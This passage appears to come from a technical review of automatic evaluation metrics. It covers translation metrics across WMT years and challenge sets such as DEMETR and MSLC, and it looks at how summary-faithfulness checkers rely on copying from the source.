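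The study then computed accuracy over a rolling window of 36 versions. For each metric, accuracy clearly declined towards the newer versions in at least 7 of the 12 translation directions. In English-to-German, the trained metrics became more accurate while BLEU and chrF became less accurate. According to the study, the overall pattern supports Ma and colleagues.

The data also cannot rule out that accuracy fell because translation systems were improving more slowly. Suppose a metric ranks the newer version higher in 90% of the pairs where it really is better, and in half of the pairs where quality hasn't changed. If 60% of pairs contain a real improvement, the metric's accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. If only 30% of pairs contain one, accuracy falls to 62% with no change in the metric. Human ratings of even a few dozen pairs from the early and late years would help to distinguish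 a weaker metric from slower progress.

The 12 directions are also less independent than they seem, because they share sentences and a developer, and neighbouring windows share nearly all their versions. A metric can get credit for tracking any steady change in style, whether or not people would like the change. I take the study as good evidence that trained metrics can follow several years of gradual change, and weak evidence that their reliability declines.

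### Old metrics on language-model translators

Large language models were a bigger change, because they learn to translate differently from earlier systems. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested metrics on translations from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 and found that metrics trained on human ratings still performed well.

The organisers have run the same 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi, a related metric that needs no reference translation, every year since 2023. Both were trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection, so their results show how unchanged metrics perform on newer systems. The table gives their average agreement with human judgments alongside that of three metrics that were not trained on ratings.

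| Metric | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.779 | 0.688 | 0.624 |
| CometKiwi | 0.782 | 0.640 | 0.505 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.754 | 0.630 | 0.674 |
| chrF | 0.694 | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| BLEU | 0.696 | 0.589 | 0.657 |

Each year's average combines different measures and languages, so scores are mainly comparable within a column. In 2024, COMET-22 still scored well above BLEU, about five years after the last WMT ratings in its training data. A later version of BLEURT, trained on ratings from 2015 to 2019, reached 0.686. The best metrics that year reached about 0.72, so newer training data and larger models together had added only a modest gain. These results are the best evidence in the WMT record that a learned metric can still work on systems newer than those it was trained on.

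In 2025 the ranking of metrics reversed. COMET-22 put 70% of system pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 78% for chrF and 85% for GPT-4.1, a general language model prompted to grade translations. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked highest on single segments.

Better translation systems are only one possible cause of the reversal, because the organisers had also changed the test. They used a program to select source texts that are hard to translate, a policy reflected in the subtitle of Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' (2025) *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy ...". Hard texts are a reasonable remedy for range restriction, because a test can't distinguish systems using sentences they all translate perfectly. But the segments were also longer and fewer than before, and the languages were more varied, including Bhojpuri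 and Maasai. Lavie and colleagues list all of these as possible reasons for the reversal and call for further analysis.

The measure of agreement is an unlikely explanation. Since 2024 the organisers have used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how confidently one system can be called better from the human ratings and from the metric's scores, so reversing two near-equal systems carries only a small penalty. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the results with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got almost the same ranking. Outdated training ratings are not the full explanation either, because MetricX-25, trained on ratings up to 2023, ordered only 71% of system pairs correctly.

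Systems that optimise against metrics probably account for part of this result. Lavie and colleagues analysed such systems by repeating the system-level test on a selection of entrants. COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77. The choice of segments may also have helped chrF, because people rated only the half of the inputs that systems had translated most differently, and the organisers used chrF to measure that difference.

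WMT's human ratings also don't cover every system. In 2024, the organisers used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate, and in 2025 they again selected systems partly by automatic metrics. If metrics badly underrated a new kind of translation system, people might never rate it, and the error would go unnoticed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. Kocmi promises human evaluation of every system in 2026.

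### Human translations as stand-ins for better systems

Researchers can't test a metric on future systems, but they can test it on professional human translations, which may resemble what those systems will produce. If a metric scores good human translations below worse machine ones, it will probably misjudge a machine that translates as well as people. This test only works if the human translations are better than the machine ones, and researchers can check that with WMT's own ratings. The table shows average MQM error points.

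| Year and language pair | Human translation | Best system | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, English to German | 2.96 | 3.72 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 4.83 | 2.10 | 12th of 16 |
| 2024, English to German | 1.84 and 2.12 | 1.58 | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 0.55 | 0.12 | 8th of 15 |
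| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 1.32 | 1.22 | 2nd of 15 |

In 2023, a human Chinese-to-English translation ranked below machine translations. Such a ranking usually points to a fault in the rating. But Freitag and colleagues checked the annotations and confirmed that the human translation contained many errors, so a metric that scored it below GPT-4's translation would have been right.

The German and Spanish results of 2024 are partly unfair to the human translators. For spoken material, the translators worked from a correct transcript, but raters compared their translations with an automatic one that contained mistakes. Human translations did not come first on news either, where the two German ones averaged 1.38 and 1.84 points against 1.00 for Claude 3.5 (lower is better). Human translation can therefore stand in for a better system only where raters have confirmed that it is better, and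 such cases are becoming rarer.

Poor human translations cause a second problem when metrics use them as references. If the reference omits a phrase, a metric may give a complete translation a lower score because it differs from the reference. Freitag and colleagues found that the bad Chinese-to-English reference lowered every metric's correlation with human ratings, and they tried building a replacement from the system outputs that raters had marked best. Scoring without references avoids the problem but can make a metric perform worse. In 2025, a metric built on OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.698 with references and 0.666 without them.

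### Telling good translations from perfect ones

Many machine translations now contain no error that a professional would mark. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found that the share of such translations in WMT data from 2022 and 2023 ranged from 19% for Chinese-to-English in 2023 to 63% for customer-support chats translated into English.

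The usual segment-level test pools translations of different sentences, so a metric can do well by detecting which sentences are hard. That does not help a user choose the best of several translations of one sentence. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. They then repeated this on sentences that every system translated without major errors. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of scores, for English-to-German in 2023, computed on samples of equal size.

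| Metric | All sentences pooled | Same sentence | Same sentence, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

The drop from the first column to the second shows that part of the learned metrics' success came from differences between sentences. BLEU, which was designed to compare translations of the same source, improved. The further drop in the last column is harder to interpret. Equal sample sizes rule out the small-sample problem of the top-N dispute, but the translations now differ by less than 5 error points and many are tied. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this, and the restricted range could produce much of the drop. *Tangled up in BLEU* mentions earlier work by Fomicheva and Specia in which metrics distinguished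 among good translations better than among bad ones. Whatever its cause, the drop matters in practice because developers use these metrics to pick the best of several good candidates.

Recognising a perfect translation requires an absolute score. Agrawal and colleagues put every metric on a scale up to 1 and checked which perfect translations scored at least 0.99. Nine of the 15 metrics gave none of them a score that high. These metrics may still rank perfect translations well. A metric trained to minimise squared error predicts the average rating of similar translations, so if perfect ones average 90 out of 100, its best prediction is 0.90. Setting a threshold for each metric on rated data would have tested more fairly whether it can separate perfect translations from the rest.

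Of the remaining metrics, XCOMET-XL and MetricX had higher precision (the share of translations they marked perfect that really were), while MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM had higher recall (the share of perfect translations they marked as perfect). GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, had the best balance of the two. But it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's own translations when people had marked errors in them, so it is risky to use for evaluating that model and perhaps its successors.

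Precision also depends on the base rate, here the share of translations that are perfect, so a metric can seem to get better at recognising perfect translations only because translation systems produce more of them.

### What the record supports

These results do not support a single verdict, because a metric can do well at one of its three uses and poorly at another. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best metric at ranking systems, yet its segment-level accuracy was 0.489, below BLEU's 0.543. Averaging over many segments cancels much of the random error in its scores, but the score for a single translation keeps all of that error.

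Age alone does not seem to make a metric much worse at ranking translation systems. The 2024 results support using a metric several years after the ratings it was trained on were collected, for languages and text lengths like those it has already handled. The Google Translate study also supports this, if newer versions really are better. The 2025 results limit this conclusion to familiar conditions. The top-N dispute suggests that a metric may misorder systems of similar quality even if its accuracy has not declined.

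The evidence that metrics can score single translations is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues found that a pooled correlation of 0.7 can fall below 0.5 when a metric is used to choose among translations of the same sentence. No result here justifies using a metric to recognise perfect translations without human checks. The 2023 and 2024 ratings of human translations also show that a professional's translation cannot be assumed to be perfect.

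## Translation test sets built from outputs that current systems seldom produce

WMT's yearly comparison tests metrics only on the output of systems that entered that year, and most of those translate well. To find out how metrics score other kinds of output, researchers have to make it themselves. They can build deliberately weak translation systems, or put a known fault into a good translation and check whether the metric's score drops. Researchers call a collection of such tests a challenge set.

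### Adding weak systems

In *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023) point out that people often use WMT's best metrics on languages and subjects that machines still translate badly. The three researchers therefore extended WMT's test of metrics to include worse translations.

The researchers trained ordinary translation models and saved copies at many points during training. The earliest copies produced repetitive nonsense, and the later ones produced passable translations. For English-to-German, they also trained models on small parts of the data. They chose copies with BLEU scores from below 1 to somewhere between 20 and 30, and read samples to confirm that quality rose from one copy to the next. These systems translated the same news texts as the WMT entrants, so every metric scored both groups.

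Nobody formally rated the weak systems' translations, so the challenge does not produce a correlation with human scores. Lo and colleagues instead plotted each metric's scores for single segments in a histogram, coloured by system, and charted each system's average. The histograms shift toward higher scores from each copy to the next if the metric separates levels of quality. If the weak systems' scores all cluster at the low end, the metric cannot rank those systems.

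Most of these patterns can't be judged right or wrong without human ratings, because nobody knows how far apart the systems should be. A reversed order is clearly wrong even without careful ratings, because nonsense is worse than a passable translation. The table lists the metrics that behaved unexpectedly in the three editions so far.

| Year | Metric | Scores for the weak systems |
|---|---|---|
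| 2023 | GEMBA-MQM | Nearly all segments at the lowest possible score |
| 2023 | XCOMET-Ensemble | A wide spread, but almost the same spread for every weak system |
| 2023 | MaTESe | Some systems in reverse order |
| 2023 | Calibri-COMET22 | A few identical scores for a great many segments |
| 2024 | PrismRefMedium, PrismRefSmall | The worst system above some better ones |
| 2025 | CometKiwi, MetricX-25 | Some of the weakest systems in the wrong order |
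| 2025 | UvA-MT | The worst system about level with the WMT entrants |

Calibri-COMET22 gave the same score to 210 English-to-German segments and a second score to another 206, while COMET's most frequent score on these segments occurred 7 times. This repetition was not clearly visible in the scores for WMT entrants alone.

UvA-MT's failure is the most serious. The metric scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to its words. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may be why near-unreadable output scored so well.

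For *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) entered their best system for each language pair in WMT so that raters would score it with MQM. The ratings for English-to-German and English-to-Spanish suggested a gap, which they call a "missing middle", between that system and the weakest of the other entrants. For *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) covered only Japanese-to-Chinese and did not enter a system, so the size of any gap that year is unknown.

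These results show that a metric can do well enough on WMT's entrants and still give absurd scores to translations outside their range. However, the results concern worse translations, whereas future systems will presumably be better, and failure on very bad translations is little evidence of failure on very good ones. GEMBA-MQM, for example, could not tell the weak systems apart but did well at recognising perfect translations in Agrawal and colleagues' test. The results on weak systems matter most to people who work on languages with little training data, and to developers who train a new system on a metric's scores, since the new system's first outputs may well be nonsense.

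### Inserting one fault at a time

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, a challenge set of about 31,000 items, from good translations. They took 100 sentences in each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected or replaced any translation with a critical error. They then made altered copies, each with exactly one change.

The set covers 35 kinds of change. Minor ones include a misspelling or a missing full stop, major ones include a word left untranslated, and critical ones include a wrong number, a wrong name or an added "not". A few serve as extremes, such as an unrelated sentence or the same words in random order. Software made many of the changes, and people made the rest, choosing plausible errors such as a wrong month that is still a number from 1 to 12.

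In one item, the original translation gives the founding year of the Chinese consulate in Houston as 1979, and the altered copy gives it as 1997. A metric passes if it scores the original higher than the copy, and fails if it scores the copy higher or the two tie. The metric's accuracy on wrong numbers is the share of such items that it passes.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a metric gives an error enough weight, since a drop of 0.001 is also a pass. The metric in the earlier two-error example, which counts content errors at a tenth of their proper weight, would pass every item with an added content error. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which compares the drop in score with the drop for an empty translation:

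sensitivity = (score of original − score of altered copy) / (score of original − score of empty translation)

Most metrics reject an empty string, so a single full stop was used instead. If the full stop scores 0.10, the drop from 0.85 to 0.83 gives a sensitivity of 0.02/(0.85 − 0.10), or about 0.03. In the two-error example, sensitivity would be one-tenth as high for a content error as for a fluency error, which would reveal the defect.

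### How 14 metrics did on DEMETR

The test covered seven metrics that compare strings of characters or words and seven that use a trained model. Most of the trained metrics passed about 95% or more of the items, led by Prism with 98.9%, while BLEU passed 78.7%. BLEU often produces ties because changing a word that already differed from the reference does not change the number of matches.

COMET-QE, a version of COMET that uses the source sentence but no reference, was much less accurate than most trained metrics, at 85.2%. The table shows its accuracy on five kinds of change. Prism-QE also works without a reference.

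| Change to the translation | COMET-QE | Prism-QE | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word written twice | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Last word written four times | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| One word left untranslated | 98.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 73.1% |
| One word too general | 78.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 69.5% |
| A phrase left out | 80.2% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 79.2% |

COMET-QE did well on the first three changes, which a reader can spot in the English text alone. To notice a missing phrase or an overly general word, a reader usually has to compare the translation with the source. When the altered copy was an unrelated but fluent sentence, COMET-QE scored the real translation higher about half the time, no better than guessing.

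COMET-QE's sensitivities show the same pattern. They were 0.46 to 0.72 for repeated words and 0.41 for two swapped words, but only 0.16 for a wrong name or a negated sentence. The metric was also more sensitive to misspelled words than to wrong names. It seems to have relied too much on how the English reads and too little on the source.

The lack of a reference cannot be the whole explanation, because Prism-QE passed 97.6% of all items without one. Training on careful ratings was not enough either, since COMET-QE was trained on MQM data, which covers errors much like those in DEMETR. Perhaps the worst errors were too rare in that data to affect training much.

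Other metrics had a milder form of the problem. The trained metrics had sensitivities between 0.004 and 0.07 to a wrong number, and between 0.086 and 0.72 to a word written four times. BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.044 to a wrong number and 0.33 to a sentence in lower case. Metrics that are less sensitive to wrong numbers than to repetition or lower case are poorly suited to evaluating a fluent translation system that occasionally gets a fact wrong.

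### Empty and unrelated output

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested more extreme cases in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They replaced one 2023 WMT entrant's translations with empty lines, unrelated sentences written by people, or the words of those sentences in random order. Both metrics in the table score from 0 to 1.

| Output | COMET-22, English to German | COMET-22, German to English | CometKiwi, German to English |
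|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant's translations | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.794 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentences, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.307 |

Under WMT's rating guidelines, an empty translation should score 0 because it conveys nothing. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, and its scores for them varied with the source sentence. In German-to-English, CometKiwi scored 8 of the 550 real translations below an empty translation of the same source.

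The level of COMET's scores also depends on the quality of its training translations. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained the metric without the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese data, the average score for an unchanged test set rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Without the best-rated quarter, it fell to 0.751. They also trained a version with the year added to each translation. Changing only that label on the test set, from 2019 to 2021, raised the average from 0.737 to 0.749. A metric trained on older and weaker translations may therefore score better ones too low, although this need not affect their ranking if all their scores are lowered equally.

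The three editions of the Metric Score Landscape Challenge found that other metrics have similar problems with missing text. In 2023, one WMT entrant returned empty translations for 14 Hebrew-to-English segments whose source was just a full stop. Lo and colleagues report that these translations received average scores of 0 from BLEU, 0.796 from COMET and 0.917 from XCOMET-Ensemble, whose highest score on that data was 0.994. GEMBA-MQM gave them its lowest score and MaTESe gave them its highest. A missing full stop is a small fault, so the high scores are partly defensible.

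That explanation does not apply to the later tests, in which whole sentences were missing. In 2024, MetricX-24-Hybrid and XCOMET gave middling to high scores to empty translations, and GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model, usually gave them its lowest score but occasionally its highest. In 2025, MetricX-25 still scored empty translations around the middle of its range. Knowles and colleagues also tried the reverse, pairing an empty source with a fluent text, as if a system had invented the translation. Polycand-2 and UvA-MT scored some of the longer texts about as highly as an average WMT translation.

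### The wrong language

A translation can be accurate but useless because it is in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues took English texts meant for translation into Russian and had COMET-22 score Ukrainian and Chinese translations from the same system that produced the Russian ones. Correct Russian translations scored 0.853, Ukrainian 0.797 and Chinese 0.536, while unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.463. If a system translated into Ukrainian one time in ten, its average score would fall by only about 0.006.

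Knowles and colleagues tested metrics on ten English sentences that were to be translated into German, comparing the scores for a human translation into German with those for a human translation into Spanish. CometKiwi scored the Spanish translation higher in six cases, while GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model, never did. In 2025 the task was to translate Japanese into Chinese, and the comparison was between output entirely in English and a readable mixture of English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT each scored the English output higher in 17 of 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. Another prompted language model, mr7.2.1, always scored the mixture higher.

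The 2025 comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, because the right score for mixed text depends on who will read it. The English text was also complete in meaning, since it was the source of both the Japanese and the Chinese. But a metric that regularly rates English above partly Chinese text is not checking for the language the user wanted.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector first and giving a score of 0 to any output that is empty or in the wrong language. This is sensible and takes little compute, but it is harder to do for closely related languages or those with poor detectors. Using a language model as the metric may not solve the problem either, although GEMBA-ESA and mr7.2.1 did well on these few segments. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that language models had particular trouble flagging translations in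 the wrong language or regional variety.

### Which of these faults language models produce

Some of these faults occur in practice. Empty outputs have appeared in WMT entries and elsewhere, and Zouhar and colleagues note that the output language is harder to control in large language models than in earlier translation systems. But a fluent language model presumably seldom produces shuffled words or the gibberish of a half-trained model.

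Language models may also refuse to translate or add text around the translation, and *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that this disrupts automatic evaluation. Neither DEMETR nor the Metric Score Landscape Challenge includes a refusal or a correct translation preceded by a sentence of commentary. Published rates for any of these faults are hard to find, so it is difficult to say which deserves the most attention.

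### Weighing the method

A challenge set can contain only faults its makers thought of. DEMETR's categories follow MQM's known error types, and the tests with empty strings began after a real system produced them. A metric that passes could still fail on a kind of error nobody has described yet.

Inserted faults may also be easier for a metric to detect than natural ones. COMET passed 95% of DEMETR's items, but an earlier version ranked the better of two real translations higher in only about 71% of pairs from WMT 2019. Different languages and noisy human ratings may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. In DEMETR the two texts are identical except for one fault, so the metric passes if it scores the faulty text even slightly lower. Two real translations usually also differ in many harmless ways, and the metric has to weigh an error against those differences. Knowles and colleagues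 likewise caution that results on their artificial language mixtures may not carry over to natural ones.

A pass rate also does not show how much a defect would distort a comparison of systems. DEMETR's overall accuracy gives a missing full stop as much weight as a wrong name, and its mix of errors is unlikely to match that of any real system. If 1% of a system's English-to-German translations were empty, its average COMET-22 score would fall by about 0.005, compared with 0.008 if empty translations scored 0. That difference of about 0.003 matters only between systems that are nearly tied, but the defect would matter a great deal if a system often returned nothing.

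The main advantage of a challenge set is that the correct answer is known in advance. A translation with the wrong year is worse than the same translation with the right one, so nobody needs to rate either, although people who know the language still have to check that each change has the intended effect. Researchers also don't need a system that makes the error to build a challenge set. In 2022, Karpinska and colleagues could measure how little a wrong number lowers a metric's score, before any translation system's remaining errors were mostly of that kind.

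## Summary-faithfulness metrics that follow copying

A challenge set tests a metric on errors that researchers create on purpose. Researchers can also test how well the metric ranks existing systems that resemble future ones. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) did this in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* for metrics that score how faithful a summary is to its source.

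A summary is faithful if it contains only statements that follow from the source document. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) uses this definition and cites findings that up to 30% of summaries by systems that write their own sentences contained factual inconsistencies. Even a true statement counts as an error if the source neither states nor implies it. The metrics in this section take the source and the summary, without a human-written reference, and return a score.

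### Why copying predicted faithfulness

Durmus and colleagues compared these metrics with two simple measures of copying. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source. Density measures how long the copied passages are. The usual formula assigns each summary word the length of the copied run it belongs to, or zero if the word is not copied, and averages these values.

Suppose the source includes this sentence: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March because it cannot afford a new roof." Here are four possible summaries.

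| Summary | Faithful? | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. | Yes | 100% | 13.0 |
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in May. | No | 92% | 11.1 |
| Mill Road will lose its library in March, since replacing the roof costs too much. | Yes | 47% | 1.0 |
| Mill Road will lose its library in May, since replacing the roof costs too much. | No | 40% | 0.7 |

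The first summary is a single copied run of 13 words, so its density is 13. The third has copied runs of 2, 3, 1 and 1 words, so its density is (4 + 9 + 1 + 1)/15, or 1.0. The third is as faithful as the first, but a metric that followed density would score it far below the second, which has the wrong month.

Many summarisers of the late 2010s copied heavily from the source article. Some picked whole sentences, and a standard baseline returned the first three. Copied sentences can mislead by what they leave out, but they seldom state anything the source does not. Systems that wrote their own sentences made more factual errors. When outputs from both kinds of system were pooled, summaries with more copying were more likely to be faithful, so a metric could agree fairly well with human judgments of faithfulness by detecting copying.

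A system loses this advantage when it improves by rewording faithfully. Suppose an older system writes nine summaries like the first for every one like the second, while a newer system always writes summaries like the third. The older system has an average density of 12.8 and makes an error in 10% of its summaries. The newer one has a density of 1.0 and makes no errors, but a metric based on density would score it far lower. Density is also little help in comparing two systems that reword, because changing March to May lowers it by only 0.3 in the reworded summary, compared with 1.9 in the copied one.

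### A metric against a trivial predictor

Durmus and colleagues studied two learned metrics, FactCC and DAE. FactCC is a version of BERT trained to predict whether an article supports a summary. Its developers made the training summaries by altering sentences from the articles, so most of these summaries probably stayed close to the articles' wording. DAE checks the grammatical links between a summary's words one by one, and its training data includes human labels of which words and links the article supports.

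The human ratings came from SummEval, a public dataset in which people rated 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail news articles, scoring faithfulness from 1 to 5. On single summaries, DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with the faithfulness ratings and FactCC had 0.36. Density did about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC, although it requires no training and doesn't take the summary's meaning into account.

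Both metrics correlated more strongly with density (0.76 for DAE and 0.59 for FactCC) than with human ratings. The human ratings had a correlation of only about 0.38 with density, so a metric that reproduced them exactly would have the same correlation. Noise in the ratings, which density doesn't have, explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what each metric adds to density. The partial correlation is the agreement between metric and ratings that remains once the part of each that density predicts has been taken out. If density's own correlation with the ratings is 0.38, the result for DAE is

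(0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)) = 0.15

and the same calculation gives 0.18 for FactCC. By this estimate, FactCC contains slightly more information about faithfulness beyond copying, even though DAE has the higher headline correlation.

Comparing a metric with a trivial predictor requires no new ratings, and it has produced similar results elsewhere. Durmus and colleagues also examined metrics for whether a chatbot's reply follows from a given Wikipedia passage, and found that coverage and density each agreed with human ratings significantly better than the two learned metrics did. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which evaluates short highlights drawn from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that simple measures such as word overlap outperformed most trainable methods on data outside their training domain.

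### Ranking the systems that resemble newer ones

To test how well each metric ranks systems, Durmus and colleagues counted how often it put the more faithful of two systems first. They did this for all 16 systems, and then only for those with an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 and a density below 30. They call this second group "abstractive faithful" and say it includes the best summarisers of the time.

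| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the abstractive faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

On all pairs, DAE looks useful, though no better than density. Within the group, every measure does worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the drop comes from range restriction, as with the translation metrics, because all the systems in the group have ratings within half a point of each other. But a narrow range alone pulls accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Perhaps the systems in the group that copied less were also slightly more faithful, so following density gave the wrong order.

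It could also be luck, because a subgroup drawn from 16 systems contains few pairs. If the subgroup had ten systems, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would score more than 12 points above or below 50% about a third of the time. The agreement between the rows adds little evidence, because all four measures depend on copying to some extent. The safest conclusion is that these results give no evidence that either learned metric can rank the group, which a developer could not have guessed from 80% accuracy over all pairs.

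The group also only loosely resembles later systems. SummEval's summaries average 63 words, so a summary with a density just under 30 can still contain copied passages of a full sentence or more. Systems that reword nearly everything would be a harder test.

### Training a metric to ignore copying

Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric that could not easily use density. They started from Electra, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. Electra converts the article and summary into an internal representation. One small network, trained on FactCC's synthetic data, predicts faithfulness from this representation, and a second network predicts density from the same representation.

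Training improves both networks at their tasks, but it reverses the density network's signal before using it to adjust Electra. This method, called adversarial training, pushes Electra to make density harder to predict while still supporting the prediction of faithfulness. The weight on the reversed signal starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the abstractive faithful group |
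|---|---|---|
| Electra, without the density network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Electra, with the density network | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The correlation with density fell to 0.28. The first row is a good control because it has the same starting model and training data, so the 31.5-point gain within the group comes from the adversarial part. Accuracy over all pairs also rose, which is a little surprising because copying was informative about the older systems.

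The result is still only 9 points better than guessing, and it comes from a small group of systems. Durmus and colleagues also had to know which cue to remove. A metric trained this way could rely on another cue that nobody has measured, such as a summary's length or how closely it follows the order of the article.

### Checkers on successive generations of summarisers

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested more metrics on nine combined collections of human labels and divided the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The newest were versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5 trained further to write summaries.

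They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%, whatever proportion of the summaries is faithful. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, nine checkers averaged 72.6% on summaries from the oldest systems and 59.8% on those from the newest. QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and looks for the answers in the source, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. A version of ChatGPT that scored summaries from 0 to 100 fell from 71.0% to 48.0%.

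Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to obvious errors, such as repetition, that newer systems no longer made. Copying is another possible cause. There was no consistent drop on XSum, a collection whose summaries use much less of the source's wording, and QAFactEval did better there on the newest systems (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%). That fits the copying explanation, since the checkers had little copying to rely on. But XSum summaries also contain more errors, so the comparison does not show whether copying caused the drop.

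*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to summaries by large language models. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries. The first four checkers are models trained for the task, and the last two are general language models given a prompt.

| Checker | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | Ten models of 2023–24, disputed articles |
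|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 53.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

From the first column to the second, three of the trained checkers lost 12 to 20 points, while Bespoke-MiniCheck and the two judges changed little. HHEM's score fell even though its training data included examples from the collection in the second column. The size of the drop also depends on how a checker is applied. When Tamber and colleagues first split the summaries into single claims, AlignScore fell only from 73.9% to 67.9%.

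The third column doesn't isolate the effect of newer summarisers, because it uses FaithBench. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built that benchmark from articles whose summaries existing checkers had disagreed about, including HHEM, TrueTeacher and a GPT-4o judge. Any checker would probably do badly on such articles, whoever wrote the summaries. Disputed labels also affect the scores. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.3% in Bao and colleagues' own test and 62.5% in Tamber and colleagues' test, which used a prompt from the same source but left out the summaries with the most ambiguous labels.

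Tamber and colleagues showed the judge nine human-labelled summaries of an article before asking about a tenth, which raised o3-mini from 68.8% to 84.0%. With these examples, o3-mini's ranking of the ten summarisers disagreed with the human ranking on 6 of 45 pairs, while the ranking on a public leaderboard that uses HHEM disagreed on 16. The leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which employs several of the researchers, so the company published evidence against its own metric. However, prompting the judge this way requires people to label summaries of every article in the test.

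### Do language-model judges also follow copying?

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested for copying more directly. They appended a random sentence from the source to unfaithful summaries, which left the error in place. For four of six metrics, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, consistently scored the corrected summaries higher.

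The judge relied partly on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources that contradicted well-known facts, each with one summary that followed the source and another that stated the real fact. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. This small effect could matter for summaries of fiction or recent events.

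They also trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All the metrics, including the judge, did worse on hard summaries. But mislabelled summaries are probably more likely than others to end up in the hard set, so even a perfect judge would appear to lose some accuracy there.

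Newer judges do fairly well on SummEval, the collection that Durmus and colleagues used. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, report that GPT-5 Mini agreed with 88.7% of the SummEval labels and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 86.9%. But the labels mark only 18.4% of the summaries as unfaithful, so a checker that always answered "faithful" would reach 81.6%. The labels are also disputable. In 63 of 100 sampled disagreements, both models contradicted the label, and two of the researchers sided with the models in 55 of those 63. They had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

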